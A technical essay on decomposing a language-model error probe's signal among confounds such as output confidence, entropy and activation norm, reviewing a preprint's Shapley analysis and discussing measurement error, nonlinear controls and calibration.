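Even with all 63 variables, the regression did not always explain the activations fully. It left 40.1% of the variance unexplained at position 12 of layer 3, because it can only add up separate effects and the activation also depends on combinations of variables.

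### A division with no remainder

Some divisions leave no remainder because of how the researcher defines the parts. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) studies how changing an image's background affects a classifier's preference between two bird species. The effect is the sum of many positive and negative contributions inside the network. Its size equals √E × √R, where E is the sum of the squared contributions and R is the squared total effect divided by E. The factor √E measures how strong the contributions are, and √R measures how much they reinforce or cancel one another.

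Suppose a product changes from a₀b₀ to a₁b₁. Changing a first credits it with (a₁ − a₀)b₀, and changing it second credits it with (a₁ − a₀)b₁. The Shapley value is the average:

share(a) = (a₁ − a₀) × (b₀ + b₁)/2

and the share of b has the same form. If a rises from 2 to 4 and b from 3 to 5, the product rises by 14, of which a gets 8 and b gets 6.

Shu applies what he calls an exact symmetric product decomposition to 1,024 images. He holds the background change fixed and compares choices between species from the same habitat with choices between species from different ones. The effect, relative to random changes, is 0.05091 larger for species from different habitats. Of this difference, 0.03608 (71%) comes from the strength of the contributions and 0.01484 (29%) from how they reinforce or cancel each other.

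These shares add up to the whole, apart from rounding, because R is calculated from the effect itself. Any positive number in place of E would also give two factors whose product is exactly the effect, so the lack of a remainder is not evidence that the two factors explain it well. The calculation also uses a linear approximation to the network. When Shu ran the network with the actual change, the difference was 0.05127, and the division leaves out the extra 0.00036. Controls on a probe are measured separately from the association they are supposed to explain, so they can fail to absorb it. In the running example, confidence and entropy fail to absorb 0.217 of the signal.

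## A published case: four controls on a probe for language-model errors

In a preprint, Carmichael examines which language models carry an internal sign of their own errors that their output confidence doesn't provide. Confidence is already available to anyone running a model, so a probe is worth adding only if it catches errors that confidence misses. He therefore controls for confidence throughout, and in an appendix he uses Shapley values to analyse how much of the probe's signal four controls absorb.

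His main result comes from comparing architectures within Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that share their training text and most of their training recipe. After he controlled for max-softmax confidence and activation norm, the correlation between probe score and loss was about 0.10 in the three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that combine information across tokens). In the other six, it was between 0.21 and 0.38. None of those six has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count.

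### Training a probe on what confidence misses

Carmichael trains his linear probe on activations from one layer of the frozen model, run on Wikipedia text. The probe predicts whether a token's loss is above or below the value expected from a regression on confidence and activation norm (the length of the activation vector). On held-out text, he computes the partial Spearman correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two variables.

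Carmichael uses one random starting point for the probe to choose the layer and averages the results over seven others. He also scales the training data with the size of the activation vector, usually using 350 tokens per entry, or about 270,000 tokens for GPT-2. On the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the partial correlation stayed near 0.15 up to 450 tokens per entry and rose to 0.215 at 600, so training a probe on too little data can make a model's signal look weak.

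The probe has therefore been steered away from confidence and norm before anyone measures how much of its signal they account for. Even so, controlling for confidence on GPT-2 lowers the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289.

The labels help explain this. The regression removes confidence from the average loss, but whether a token's loss is above that average can still depend on confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one candidate a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. Its expected loss is 0.56, and the actual loss exceeds that only when one of the ten is right, which happens 10% of the time. At another token, the model gives one candidate 0.2, eight others 0.05 each and 160 others 0.0025 each. The expected loss is 3.92, and the actual loss exceeds it 40% of the time.

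A straight line through these two expected losses falls by 4.8 per unit of confidence, close to the coefficient of about −5 that Carmichael reports on four models. Even when the regression predicts the average loss exactly at both levels of confidence, the unconfident tokens will get the "above" label four times as often as the confident ones. A probe trained on these labels does better if it estimates confidence.

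A probe trained directly on the loss would have even more reason to use confidence, so confidence would probably absorb more of its signal.

Because the same two controls define both the labels and the evaluation, the procedure might also produce its own result. Carmichael gives three pieces of evidence against this. Fitting the regression on a separate set of documents changed the partial correlation by at most 0.017 on four models. On GPT-2, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on the real labels. The same procedure gives 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 3B but only 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is similar in size. These results are good evidence that the labels don't guarantee a high score, but they don't help decide how to divide the raw signal among the controls.

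### Confidence, norm and entropy on three models

For three models, Carmichael reports the correlation between score and loss under several sets of controls.

| Controls applied | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence and norm, removed by a small neural network | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
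| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

He doesn't calculate Shapley values from these figures, but the top four rows are enough to do so for confidence and norm. Averaging over the two orderings gives the shares below, with percentages of the raw signal in brackets.

| Model | Confidence | Norm | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.225 (44%) | 0.000 (0%) | 0.289 (56%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.410 (63%) | 0.000 (0%) | 0.240 (37%) |
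| Pythia 410M | 0.094 (54%) | −0.026 (−15%) | 0.107 (61%) |

The order of the controls matters much only on Pythia 410M. The negative share there looks more like suppression than rescaling. Under rescaling, the norm is unrelated to the probe's score, and it would need a correlation of about 0.56 with the loss to raise the measured association from 0.175 to 0.212. Correlations of about 0.175 in size are enough under suppression, where the norm correlates with the score and the loss in opposite directions. Carmichael doesn't report either correlation, so the only reason to favor suppression here is that it requires weaker correlations.

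He doesn't give a sampling error for any of these shares either. The closest he comes is a bootstrap over documents on Qwen 2.5 7B, which put the partial correlation at 0.238 with a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.270. It used only 30 resamples, so the ends of the interval are rough. Errors in two correlations computed from the same tokens tend to go in the same direction, so the difference between the correlations could be more precise than either one. Still, a share of −0.026 on one model is weak evidence for any claim about activation norms.

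In the neural-network row, the remaining correlation is higher than under linear adjustment on all three models. On GPT-2, the two controls absorb 38% of the raw signal with the network, compared with 44% with linear regression. This seems odd at first, because a network can remove curved relations that a linear regression misses and so should absorb at least as much. Rescaling could explain the difference if the network predicts the loss better and so leaves less of its variance. Carmichael takes the row as evidence that a curved relation between confidence and loss isn't the source of the remaining signal, and that seems right for these three models.

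### What entropy adds

Carmichael tested logit entropy only after controlling for confidence and norm. His figure of 27% for GPT-2 is a percentage of the signal left after those two controls, not of the raw signal. The table gives both signals.

| Model | Drop when entropy is added last | Percentage of raw signal | Percentage of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.078 | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.137 | 21% | 57% |
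| Pythia 410M | 0.072 | 41% | 67% |

Only the percentage of the raw signal can be added to the shares of confidence and norm. On GPT-2, 44% plus 15% gives 59%, the share that all three controls absorb together. Adding 44% and 27% would give 71%, which is meaningless because the two percentages have different denominators.

With entropy included, the totals are 59% on GPT-2, 84% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 80% on Pythia 410M. On Pythia 410M, entropy absorbs more when added last (0.072) than confidence and norm absorb together (0.068). Carmichael's claim that confidence dominates the absorption on all three models holds against the norm, but not necessarily against entropy, which he measured only when added last.

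### The 60.3% average

The preprint's headline figure is the share of the raw correlation that confidence and norm together absorb. Across 14 models from six families, this share averages 60.3% (± 7.0 percentage points), ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Carmichael calls it the part of the signal that is due to confidence. That description is fair for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the norm absorbs almost nothing, but he gives no separate figures for the other 12 models. Because the average excludes entropy, it understates how much of the signal simple summaries of the model's output can account for.

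He also argues that absorption is higher where less signal remains, and treats this as evidence that the two are the same property. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the absorbed fraction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the partial correlation to the raw one. Two models with a raw correlation of 0.5 and partial correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 must have absorbed fractions of 40% and 80%.

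The pattern also has exceptions in his own data. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the controls absorb 64.5% of the signal and leave a partial correlation of 0.237. On Llama 3.2 3B they absorb slightly less, 63.8%, but leave only 0.091. On Pythia 410M, which isn't among the 14, they absorb just 39% but leave only 0.107, because the raw signal was so small.

The average has changed between versions of the preprint. Carmichael posted version 3.0.0 on 23 April 2026 under the title *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, with a warning that its results and analysis might be incomplete or incorrect.

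| Version | Models | Signal absorbed by confidence and norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 13 | 48.6% to 75.8% in 12 of them |
| 3.3.0 | 13 | 57.7% on average |
| 5.1.0 | 14 | 60.3% on average, from 43.8% to 75.8% |

Adding a 14th model can't by itself have raised the average absorption from 57.7% to 60.3%, because the new model would have needed an absorption of about 94%, and the reported maximum is 75.8%. Carmichael must also have remeasured or replaced some models.

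He has also softened one conclusion. In version 3.3.0 he wrote that published probes for error or decision quality overstate their independent signal "by a factor of two to three" if they don't control for confidence. In version 5.1.0 he writes that they may substantially overstate it. The weaker wording is better because his percentages come from his own probes and training labels, and he didn't re-analyse the published probes.

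### Four controls and 24 orderings

Carmichael uses four controls in the Shapley decomposition: confidence, entropy, geometric typicality and token frequency. Of the two earlier controls, he keeps confidence and drops activation norm.

Geometric typicality is the Mahalanobis distance of an activation h from the average activation μ in the probe's training data:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Multiplying by its inverse measures each deviation relative to how much the activations normally vary in that direction. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 0.1. A deviation of 10 in the first entry gives a distance of 1, while a deviation of 1 in the second gives a distance of 10. Despite the name, a larger distance means a less typical activation.

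That second deviation would barely change the norm if the first entry were large. This matters because on GPT-2 the probe relies on directions in which the activations vary little. The ten directions of greatest variance account for only 3.7% of the probe's direction. Typicality is therefore a more promising control than the norm.

Typicality has its own weakness, though, because it measures distance from the average, which is the same on either side, while a linear probe's score rises on one side and falls on the other. If the activations were spread symmetrically around their average, typicality would be uncorrelated with every linear score and would absorb no covariance on its own. Any covariance it absorbs alone has to come from asymmetry in the activations.

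Token frequency is the natural logarithm of a token's share of the text used to train the probe. A token that makes up one in 100 gets −4.6, and one that makes up one in 100,000 gets −11.5. Carmichael's definition leaves open whether this is the token the model has just read or the one it is about to predict. The choice could matter a lot. Rare next tokens tend to have high losses, but nobody monitoring the model would know the next token's frequency before it appeared.

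Besides the four controls, he tried bigram surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token given only the token before it, and reports that it does not account for the signal.

Together, the four controls account for about 67% of the raw signal, leaving about 33%. Across the 24 possible orderings of the controls, confidence's share ranges from −2% to 26% and entropy's from 5% to 36%. The order changes only the individual shares, because their sum telescopes to the same total and leaves the same remainder in every ordering.

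He doesn't give the four Shapley values, or any range for typicality or frequency, but the ranges he gives for confidence and entropy limit what their Shapley values can be. Each of a control's eight marginal contributions has a weight of at least 1/12 in the average. Confidence's contributions range from −2% to 26% of the raw signal, so its Shapley value is at most (11 × 26 − 2)/12 = 23.7% and at least (26 − 11 × 2)/12 = 0.3%. By the same reasoning, entropy's Shapley value is between 7.6% and 33.4%.

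These limits overlap too much to show whether confidence or entropy has the larger share. Together, the two can account for at most 57.1% of the raw signal, so typicality and token frequency must account for at least 10% between them, allowing for rounding. Carmichael discusses confidence as the main confound but does not indicate that typicality and token frequency contribute this much.

### A mismatch with the single-control results

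Confidence comes first in six of the 24 orderings. In those six, its share is what it absorbs alone, so its maximum share over all orderings can't be lower than that. Carmichael reports a maximum of 26%, but in his single-control results, confidence alone absorbs 43.8% on GPT-2, 47.4% on Pythia 410M and 63.7% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The two sets of results can't both describe the same probe, model and value function. Carmichael doesn't name the model or the value function for the four-control analysis, so it is worth checking whether a different choice of either would remove the conflict.

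A different value function doesn't seem to help. On GPT-2, these are the shares that confidence would absorb alone under the likeliest candidates:

| Value function | Share absorbed by confidence alone on GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Drop in correlation | 43.8% |
| Drop in covariance | at least 43.8% |
| Drop in squared correlation | 68% |
| Drop in information, if the variables are jointly normal | 72% |

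The covariance figure is a lower bound because the residuals vary no more than the original ranks, so the remaining covariance can't exceed the partial correlation of 0.289. Residualising only the probe's score would also give a drop of at least 43.8%. Ordinary R-squared might give a lower figure, but it can't produce the −2% because it never falls when a control is added. The neural-network adjustment lowers the share to 38% for confidence and norm together, which is still well above 26%.

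Choosing another of the 14 models wouldn't easily explain it either. Confidence and norm together absorb at least 43.8% on every model, so for confidence alone to absorb no more than 26%, the norm would have to add at least 18 percentage points when included after confidence. On the three models with separate figures, the norm added 0, −1 and −9 points.

The total of 67% is weak evidence that the model was GPT-2. Confidence, norm and entropy already absorb 59% on GPT-2, which leaves a plausible 8 points for typicality and frequency. On the other two models, the same three controls absorb 80% or more, so the total for four controls would have to be lower than the total for three. That could happen if the new controls contributed negatively or if leaving out the norm made a large difference, but neither seems likely.

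Carmichael may have used a different layer, a differently trained probe, measurements from an earlier version of the project or another definition of the raw signal. One of the figures may also be wrong. The preprint doesn't settle which explanation is right, but his code and result files are public, and the script behind the decomposition is the natural place to check. Until someone explains the mismatch, the range of −2% to 26% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the probe's signal that confidence absorbs.

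Publishing all 15 values of v would have made the problem easy to spot. In any Shapley analysis of controls, each control's share when it comes first must equal the drop from applying that control alone, which provides a simple check.

### Related work on probes

A brief search turned up no other study that uses Shapley values to divide a probe's signal among confounds. The nearest is *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), which trains probes to predict grammatical properties of a target word from a multilingual language model. Perturbing the sentence generally lowers the probes' accuracy, and the paper uses Shapley values to divide this loss among nine token positions relative to the target word.

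These players are parts of the input, so a large share means that the average word in that position helps the probe with its task, whereas a large share for a confound might suggest that the probe has measured the wrong thing. The value function is also scaled so that the shares of the nine positions always add up to 100%. This works for comparing positions, but it leaves no remainder. If Carmichael had scaled his shares this way, his results would not have shown the 33% that his controls fail to absorb.

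Shen and colleagues come closer to the problem of confounds, though without Shapley values, by removing correlated features separately and together, which they describe as standard regression analysis. The same design would show how much confidence and entropy overlap in Carmichael's probes. It requires four correlations per model: the raw one, one with each control alone, and one with both. Carmichael has already published the raw correlation and the one after controlling for confidence for GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M. A researcher with the stored scores, losses and model outputs could calculate the other two for each model without training another probe.

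## What the unattributed remainder can and cannot show

The remainder is the part of a probe's raw signal left after applying the chosen controls, as the researcher measured and modelled them. In the running example it is 0.217 out of 0.500, and Carmichael's four controls leave about 33%. Neither Shapley averaging nor the choice of ordering changes the remainder.

The remainder may reflect information about upcoming errors that the activations contain and the output lacks. It can also come from a control that the researcher left out or measured badly, from a nonlinear relationship that a linear regression misses, or from chance.

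The remainder of a probe's signal also differs from the unexplained variance of an ordinary regression. De Varda and colleagues use the LMG method to divide the R-squared of a model's correctness among five predictors, with probes and output confidence among their measures. The unexplained variance there is variation in correctness that none of the five predicts, so it doesn't measure what the probes pick up beyond confidence.

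### Chance and selection

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. In Carmichael's shuffled-label test on GPT-2, the ten shuffled probes averaged 0.014 ± 0.019, far below the real probe's 0.292. On Pythia 1.4B, where the signal is weak, the shuffled probes averaged −0.002 ± 0.036 and the real one scored 0.106. With only ten shuffles, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/11 (about 0.09), so the distance between the real probe and the shuffled average is more informative. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that distance is about 15 standard deviations on GPT-2 and 3 on Pythia 1.4B. As with control tasks, passing this test doesn't rule out a confound.

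Carmichael reports the layer with the highest partial correlation, which favours lucky results. To check for this, he measured the chosen layer again on separate test data for 12 models. Nine scored lower, but the average gap was only 4.3%. The largest was 14.1%, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the partial correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Choosing the best layer can't explain a remainder of 0.2 or more on these models.

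With a smaller dataset, a probe's advantage over its confounds can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to entropy, but with 135 families of problems the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding hidden states to a model that combined the other predictors raised its AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for that gain also narrowly included zero. Entropy alone had an AUC of 0.727, higher than the combined model's before hidden states were added, so part of the gain may reflect a poor baseline. The same probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than a text classifier's, which would have looked like a clear success without the comparison to entropy.

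### Controls nobody included

Adding one more control can change the remainder a great deal. These are the percentages of the raw signal left on Carmichael's three models before and after he adds entropy:

| Model | Confidence and norm | Confidence, norm and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 16% |
| Pythia 410M | 61% | 20% |

Before entropy is added to the controls, Pythia 410M has the largest remainder of the three models as a share of its raw signal. After entropy is added, it has about half as much as GPT-2. Any comparison of remainders between models therefore depends on which controls are included.

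Confidence and entropy together don't describe the whole output distribution. Suppose that at some tokens a model gives its top candidate a probability of 0.5 and five others 0.1 each. At other tokens it gives the top candidate 0.5, one other 0.4, and 256 others about 0.0004 each. Confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 1.50 in both cases. If the model is perfectly calibrated, a token of the first kind has a higher loss than one of the second kind 45% of the time, a lower loss 30% of the time, and the same loss otherwise. A probe that separates the two kinds will therefore keep a positive rank correlation with loss after both controls, even though it has picked up only the shape of the output distribution. This can happen because tokens with the same entropy have the same average loss, but Spearman correlation depends on how individual losses rank.

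Omitted controls can also be properties of the input. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains probes to detect errors by comparing a clean and a corrupted version of the same problem. This holds the problem fixed, but the corrupted version contains a different value, so that value's digits, units or length can still reveal the label. The paper tests for this by leaving one type of error out of the training data and evaluating the probe on that type. A probe that depends on a cue found only in some types of error should fail on the others, but the test would not detect dependence on a cue that every type shares.

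Collecting more data doesn't fix an omitted control. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (Shavit, 2026) makes this point about a proposed experiment that would correlate people's inconsistency on a perceptual task with their inconsistency on a judgment task. Shavit would first regress each score on its own control for general response consistency, but he argues that the remaining correlation could not identify a common cause at any sample size.

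### Controls measured with error

A researcher can include the right confound and still leave much of its effect in the remainder. Suppose a hidden confound is the only connection between the probe's score and the loss, and it correlates at 0.7 with each. The score and the loss then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Controlling for the confound itself would reduce that correlation to zero.

The researcher has only a noisy measurement of it, with a reliability of 0.7. Reliability is the fraction of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing measured and not from noise. The measurement correlates at √0.7 = 0.837 with the confound, and so at 0.7 × 0.837 = 0.586 with the score and the loss. The partial correlation is then

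(0.49 − 0.586²) / (1 − 0.586²) = 0.147 / 0.657 = 0.224

The control leaves 46% of the raw signal, even though there is nothing in it except the confound.

A second measurement with independent noise helps. Using both is equivalent here to using their average, which has a reliability of 0.82, and the partial correlation falls to 0.145. Further measurements lower it slowly:

| Noisy measurements | Partial correlation | Remainder | Shapley value of each |
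|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | 46% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.145 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.071 | 14% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 8% | 9% |

Here a single confound accounts for the whole signal. With two measurements of it, the Shapley values give 35% of the signal to each and leave 30% unexplained. Someone who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that there were two equally important confounds and something new in the activations.

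*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream and drowning, both of which increase on hot days. In 120 simulated days, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, lowered the correlation only to 0.33. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a spurious partial correlation 92% of the time.

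They also found that larger samples make false positives more common. The leftover correlation is about the same size in any sample, but it is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger one. With 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 25%. Probe studies often use hundreds of thousands of tokens, so even a tiny p-value for the remainder doesn't rule out a noisy control as the cause.

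Press reaches a similar result in simulations where one hidden variable influences every answer in a survey. The spurious association shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the total number of predictors in the regression. In his real survey data, days of drinking still predicted the use of spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide after he added cigarette use, which brought the number of controls to more than 20.

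Christensen and Vebman (2026) are more optimistic in *Regression with Many Generated Controls*. When a confound can't be observed directly, such as the severity of a patient's illness, they propose having language models rate it from medical records many times with different prompts. With enough ratings, the independent noise averages out. A probe researcher could measure the difficulty of a question the same way.

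This works only if the ratings contain enough information to account for the confounding, so a fact missing from the medical records remains a problem however many prompts one uses. With ordinary linear regression, the confound's effect on the outcome must also be a weighted sum of the patterns that the ratings follow once the noise is removed. If every rating rises in a straight line with severity but severity has a curved effect on the outcome, linear regression can't remove all of that effect. Christensen and Vebman therefore recommend a regression that allows the controls to have curved effects, which requires weaker assumptions about the ratings.

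Whether output confidence is a noisy control depends on what it is controlling for. The researcher computes max-softmax confidence exactly, so it has no measurement error as a number that a monitoring system could use. If the confound is the model's uncertainty in some broader sense, confidence is only one imperfect measure of it. Token frequency also has sampling error. In a training set of 270,000 tokens, about the size Carmichael uses for GPT-2, a token with a true frequency of one in 100,000 appears 2.7 times on average, and its count can easily be 1 or 5.

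A simple calculation shows how much noise it would take to explain a result. If the noise is independent of everything else, a hidden confound behind control C could produce the whole raw signal when C's reliability is

r(s,C) × r(y,C) / r(s,y)

For confidence in the running example, this is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 0.72. Controlling for confidence alone left a partial correlation of 0.219, but if confidence measured an underlying confound with a reliability of 0.72, that confound could account for the entire remaining correlation. A researcher who believes the true reliability is well above 0.72 can reject this explanation. The calculation needs only three correlations, so there is little reason not to report it.

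### Relations that a linear regression misses

Suppose a probe's score and the loss are both high at the beginning and end of a document and low in the middle. Position then has almost no correlation with either. In a linear regression, it accounts for almost none of the relation between score and loss, although it might be the only reason they are related. Ranking the variables doesn't help, since both score and loss fall and then rise with position. Even a relation that only rises can stay curved after ranking if it is noisy.

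One test is to sort the tokens into narrow bands by the value of the control and compute the correlation between score and loss within each band. This becomes impractical with several controls because each band contains too few tokens. The alternative is a more flexible regression, such as the small neural network that Carmichael trained to predict loss from confidence and activation norm.

On GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M, this nonlinear control removed less signal than the linear one. But on Llama 3.2 3B it removed all the signal, leaving −0.005, whereas the linear control left 0.091. Carmichael mentions this result to show that the gap between Llama and Qwen models persists, but it's also a good reason to run the check on every model.

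The neural network can correct only for the controls it receives, so a stronger test would give it entropy as well.

### Readable, absent or used

A remainder that passes all these checks supports a fairly modest claim. Papers on probes often make stronger claims, which need other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The signal is readable beyond these controls | A remainder on new data, with checks for chance, noise in the controls and curved relations |
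| The signal is absent from the output | A comparison with the best predictor that uses the full output distribution |
| The network uses the signal | Interventions that change the signal and measure what the network does |

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides fairly good evidence for a modest claim, that its probe adds predictive information beyond the measured controls. The baseline regression contains the model's stated confidence, its verdict on its own answer, the answer's average log-probability, and an estimate from repeated sampling of how reliably the model can recall the fact. Adding the probe's score raised the AUC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer was right. Features of the text added nothing. The p-values were below 10⁻²³, but several of the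 baseline controls are probably noisy measures of the model's uncertainty, so the size of the improvement is more informative than its significance.

### Is the signal absent from the output?

Carmichael tests this with what he calls the output-controlled residual. He trains a small neural network to predict the loss from the model's final-layer activations, then adds its prediction to the regression as a third control, alongside confidence and norm. The model computes its next-token probabilities from those activations, so the prediction is meant to capture any information the output contains about the loss. On GPT-2, adding this control lowers the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. About half of the middle-layer signal therefore remains, and Carmichael calls this remainder output-independent.

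That description is too strong, because the network may not have learned everything the final layer contains. His other results suggest that it missed some of it. Entropy is a single number that the final-layer activations determine exactly, so a good predictor based on those activations should absorb at least about as much as entropy does.

| Model | Confidence, norm and entropy | Confidence, norm and final-layer prediction |
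|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.211 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.035 | 0.043 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M, entropy leaves a smaller remainder than the trained predictor does. The two were measured separately, from slightly different starting values (0.240 for entropy and 0.255 for the predictor on Qwen), but entropy also removes a larger share of its starting value on Qwen, 57% compared with 46%. Carmichael found that the residual on Qwen stayed stable when he widened the network from 64 to 512 units, so the network's size probably wasn't the problem, but the amount of training data or the training procedure could be. A better test would include entropy and the trained prediction together.

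A strict version of the claim is also hard to satisfy. GPT-2 outputs tens of thousands of probabilities at each token, but its final activation has only 768 entries, so the full list of probabilities determines that activation almost completely. Information is absent from the output in this strict sense only if it is absent from the final layer at that token.

A more useful question is whether the model's probabilities reflect the information. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study this for models that give a probability to a yes-or-no label. The entropy of such a model's prediction is its own estimate of its loss. They prove that a separate predictor can beat this estimate if and only if the model fails multicalibration, which requires its probabilities to be right on average within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall.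 The result covers predictors that use the model's internal representations, as probes do.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on a set of questions, and the answer is yes for 80% of them. Its entropy and average loss are both 0.50. But its activations distinguish half of the questions, where yes is right 90% of the time, from the other half, where it is right 70% of the time. The average loss is 0.36 in the first half and 0.64 in the second, so a probe that separates the halves predicts loss better than entropy does. The probe also shows how to improve the model, since giving "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 in the two halves would lower the average loss to 0.47.

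Gollakota and colleagues conclude that a loss predictor shouldn't have much advantage over entropy once a model is well trained. A large remainder would then be evidence of a fixable flaw in the model's probabilities.

This suggests a direct test for language models, which is to sort the tokens by the probe's score and compare the average loss with the average entropy at each score level. If the two agree at every level, the test reveals no error in the model's probabilities, and the remainder probably comes from features of the output that the controls left out, as in the example with 256 unlikely tokens. If the loss exceeds the entropy at high scores, the model is overconfident there, and raising the temperature slightly at those tokens to spread the probabilities more evenly must lower the average loss. A lower loss on new text would show that the activations contain information the model's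 probabilities don't reflect.

### What the surviving signal catches

Carmichael also tests whether the probe finds errors that confidence misses. For ordinary text, he counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, so half of all tokens count as errors. Confidence and the probe each flag the same percentage of tokens, and he counts the errors that only the probe flags.

On GPT-2, the probe alone catches 10.8% of all errors when each method flags 10% of tokens, and 14.9% when each flags 20%. Even random flags would hit some errors that confidence missed, and Carmichael calculates that a random ranker would catch 8.1% and 13.0%. The probe's advantage over random flagging is therefore 2.7 percentage points at the lower rate and 1.9 at the higher one.

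The random baseline also shows what share of the errors confidence catches. Random flags on 10% of tokens catch about a tenth of the errors that confidence missed. They caught 8.1% of all errors, so confidence missed about 81% and caught 19%. No method could catch more than 20% by flagging 10% of tokens. By the same reasoning, confidence catches 35% of the errors when it flags 20% of tokens, while flagging 10% with each method catches about 30% in total. Confidence alone may therefore be better for someone willing to check 20% of tokens, although the comparison is slightly unfair to the pair because their flags overlap and so cover less than 20%.

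The preprint's abstract gives a more impressive figure: at a 20% flag rate, the probe catches about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence misses. This comes from question-answering tasks, where the share was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine model-task combinations. Carmichael acknowledges that he didn't compute a random baseline for these tasks. On GPT-2's ordinary text, flagging at random catches 13.0%, so one in eight is not yet evidence that the probe helps.

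The size of the remainder also predicts these catches poorly. Qwen 2.5 7B has a partial correlation of 0.255 and Llama 3.1 8B has 0.093, but at a 10% flag rate their probes catch almost the same share of errors, 9.8% and 9.7%.

The probe does worst on confident falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUC among confident wrong answers was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 on three models, close to guessing. One would expect this of a probe for loss, because a popular misconception is a likely continuation of the text and so can have low loss even though it is false.

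Other comparisons with output-based scores are also mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), output-based confidence scores generally had lower calibration error than hidden-state probes after recalibration. But a linear probe had the best Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by a small margin (0.184 versus 0.187).

### Transfer to other text

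A signal that the network represents generally should also appear in text unlike the probe's training data. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to C4, a collection of web pages. The probes kept between 45% and 75% of their partial correlation on seven models. For GPT-2, the partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.086 on OpenWebText, another web collection, but rose to 0.539 on Python code. Carmichael suggests that the GPT-2 probe may detect structural difficulty, such as whether a bracket is about to close, which is clearer in code. If so, the controls should include a measure of syntactic predictability.

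Probes trained on C4 mostly failed, with negative partial correlations on five of the seven models. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.190 on C4, while the one trained on C4 scored −0.021. So a better linear direction existed in the same activations, but training on C4 didn't find it. Carmichael attributes this failure to noisier labels on web text.

He concludes that some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, don't preserve a readable signal, and he supports this with tests using larger probes, other layers and more training data. Those tests make the conclusion more plausible, but the C4 result shows that a trained probe can score about zero even when a usable signal is present. A remainder near zero therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the information.

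### Does the network use it?

Carmichael states that his measure concerns what a linear probe can extract, not what the model's own computation uses. Activations can contain information that has no effect on later layers.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the correct answer seems to be present but unused. When a model had chosen the wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The information therefore reached the last layer, and it may have influenced the output even though the model chose wrongly, since the right answer could have received the second-highest probability.

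To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the property in the activations, let the model finish its computation, and measure how its behaviour changes. The change has to be complete, leaving no trace of the old value, and selective, leaving other properties unchanged. Canby and colleagues used separate probes to measure both in BERT, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees in number with its subject. Completeness and selectivity run from 0 to 1, and reliability here means their harmonic mean.

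| Intervention in the final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, which switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP, which tries to erase the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

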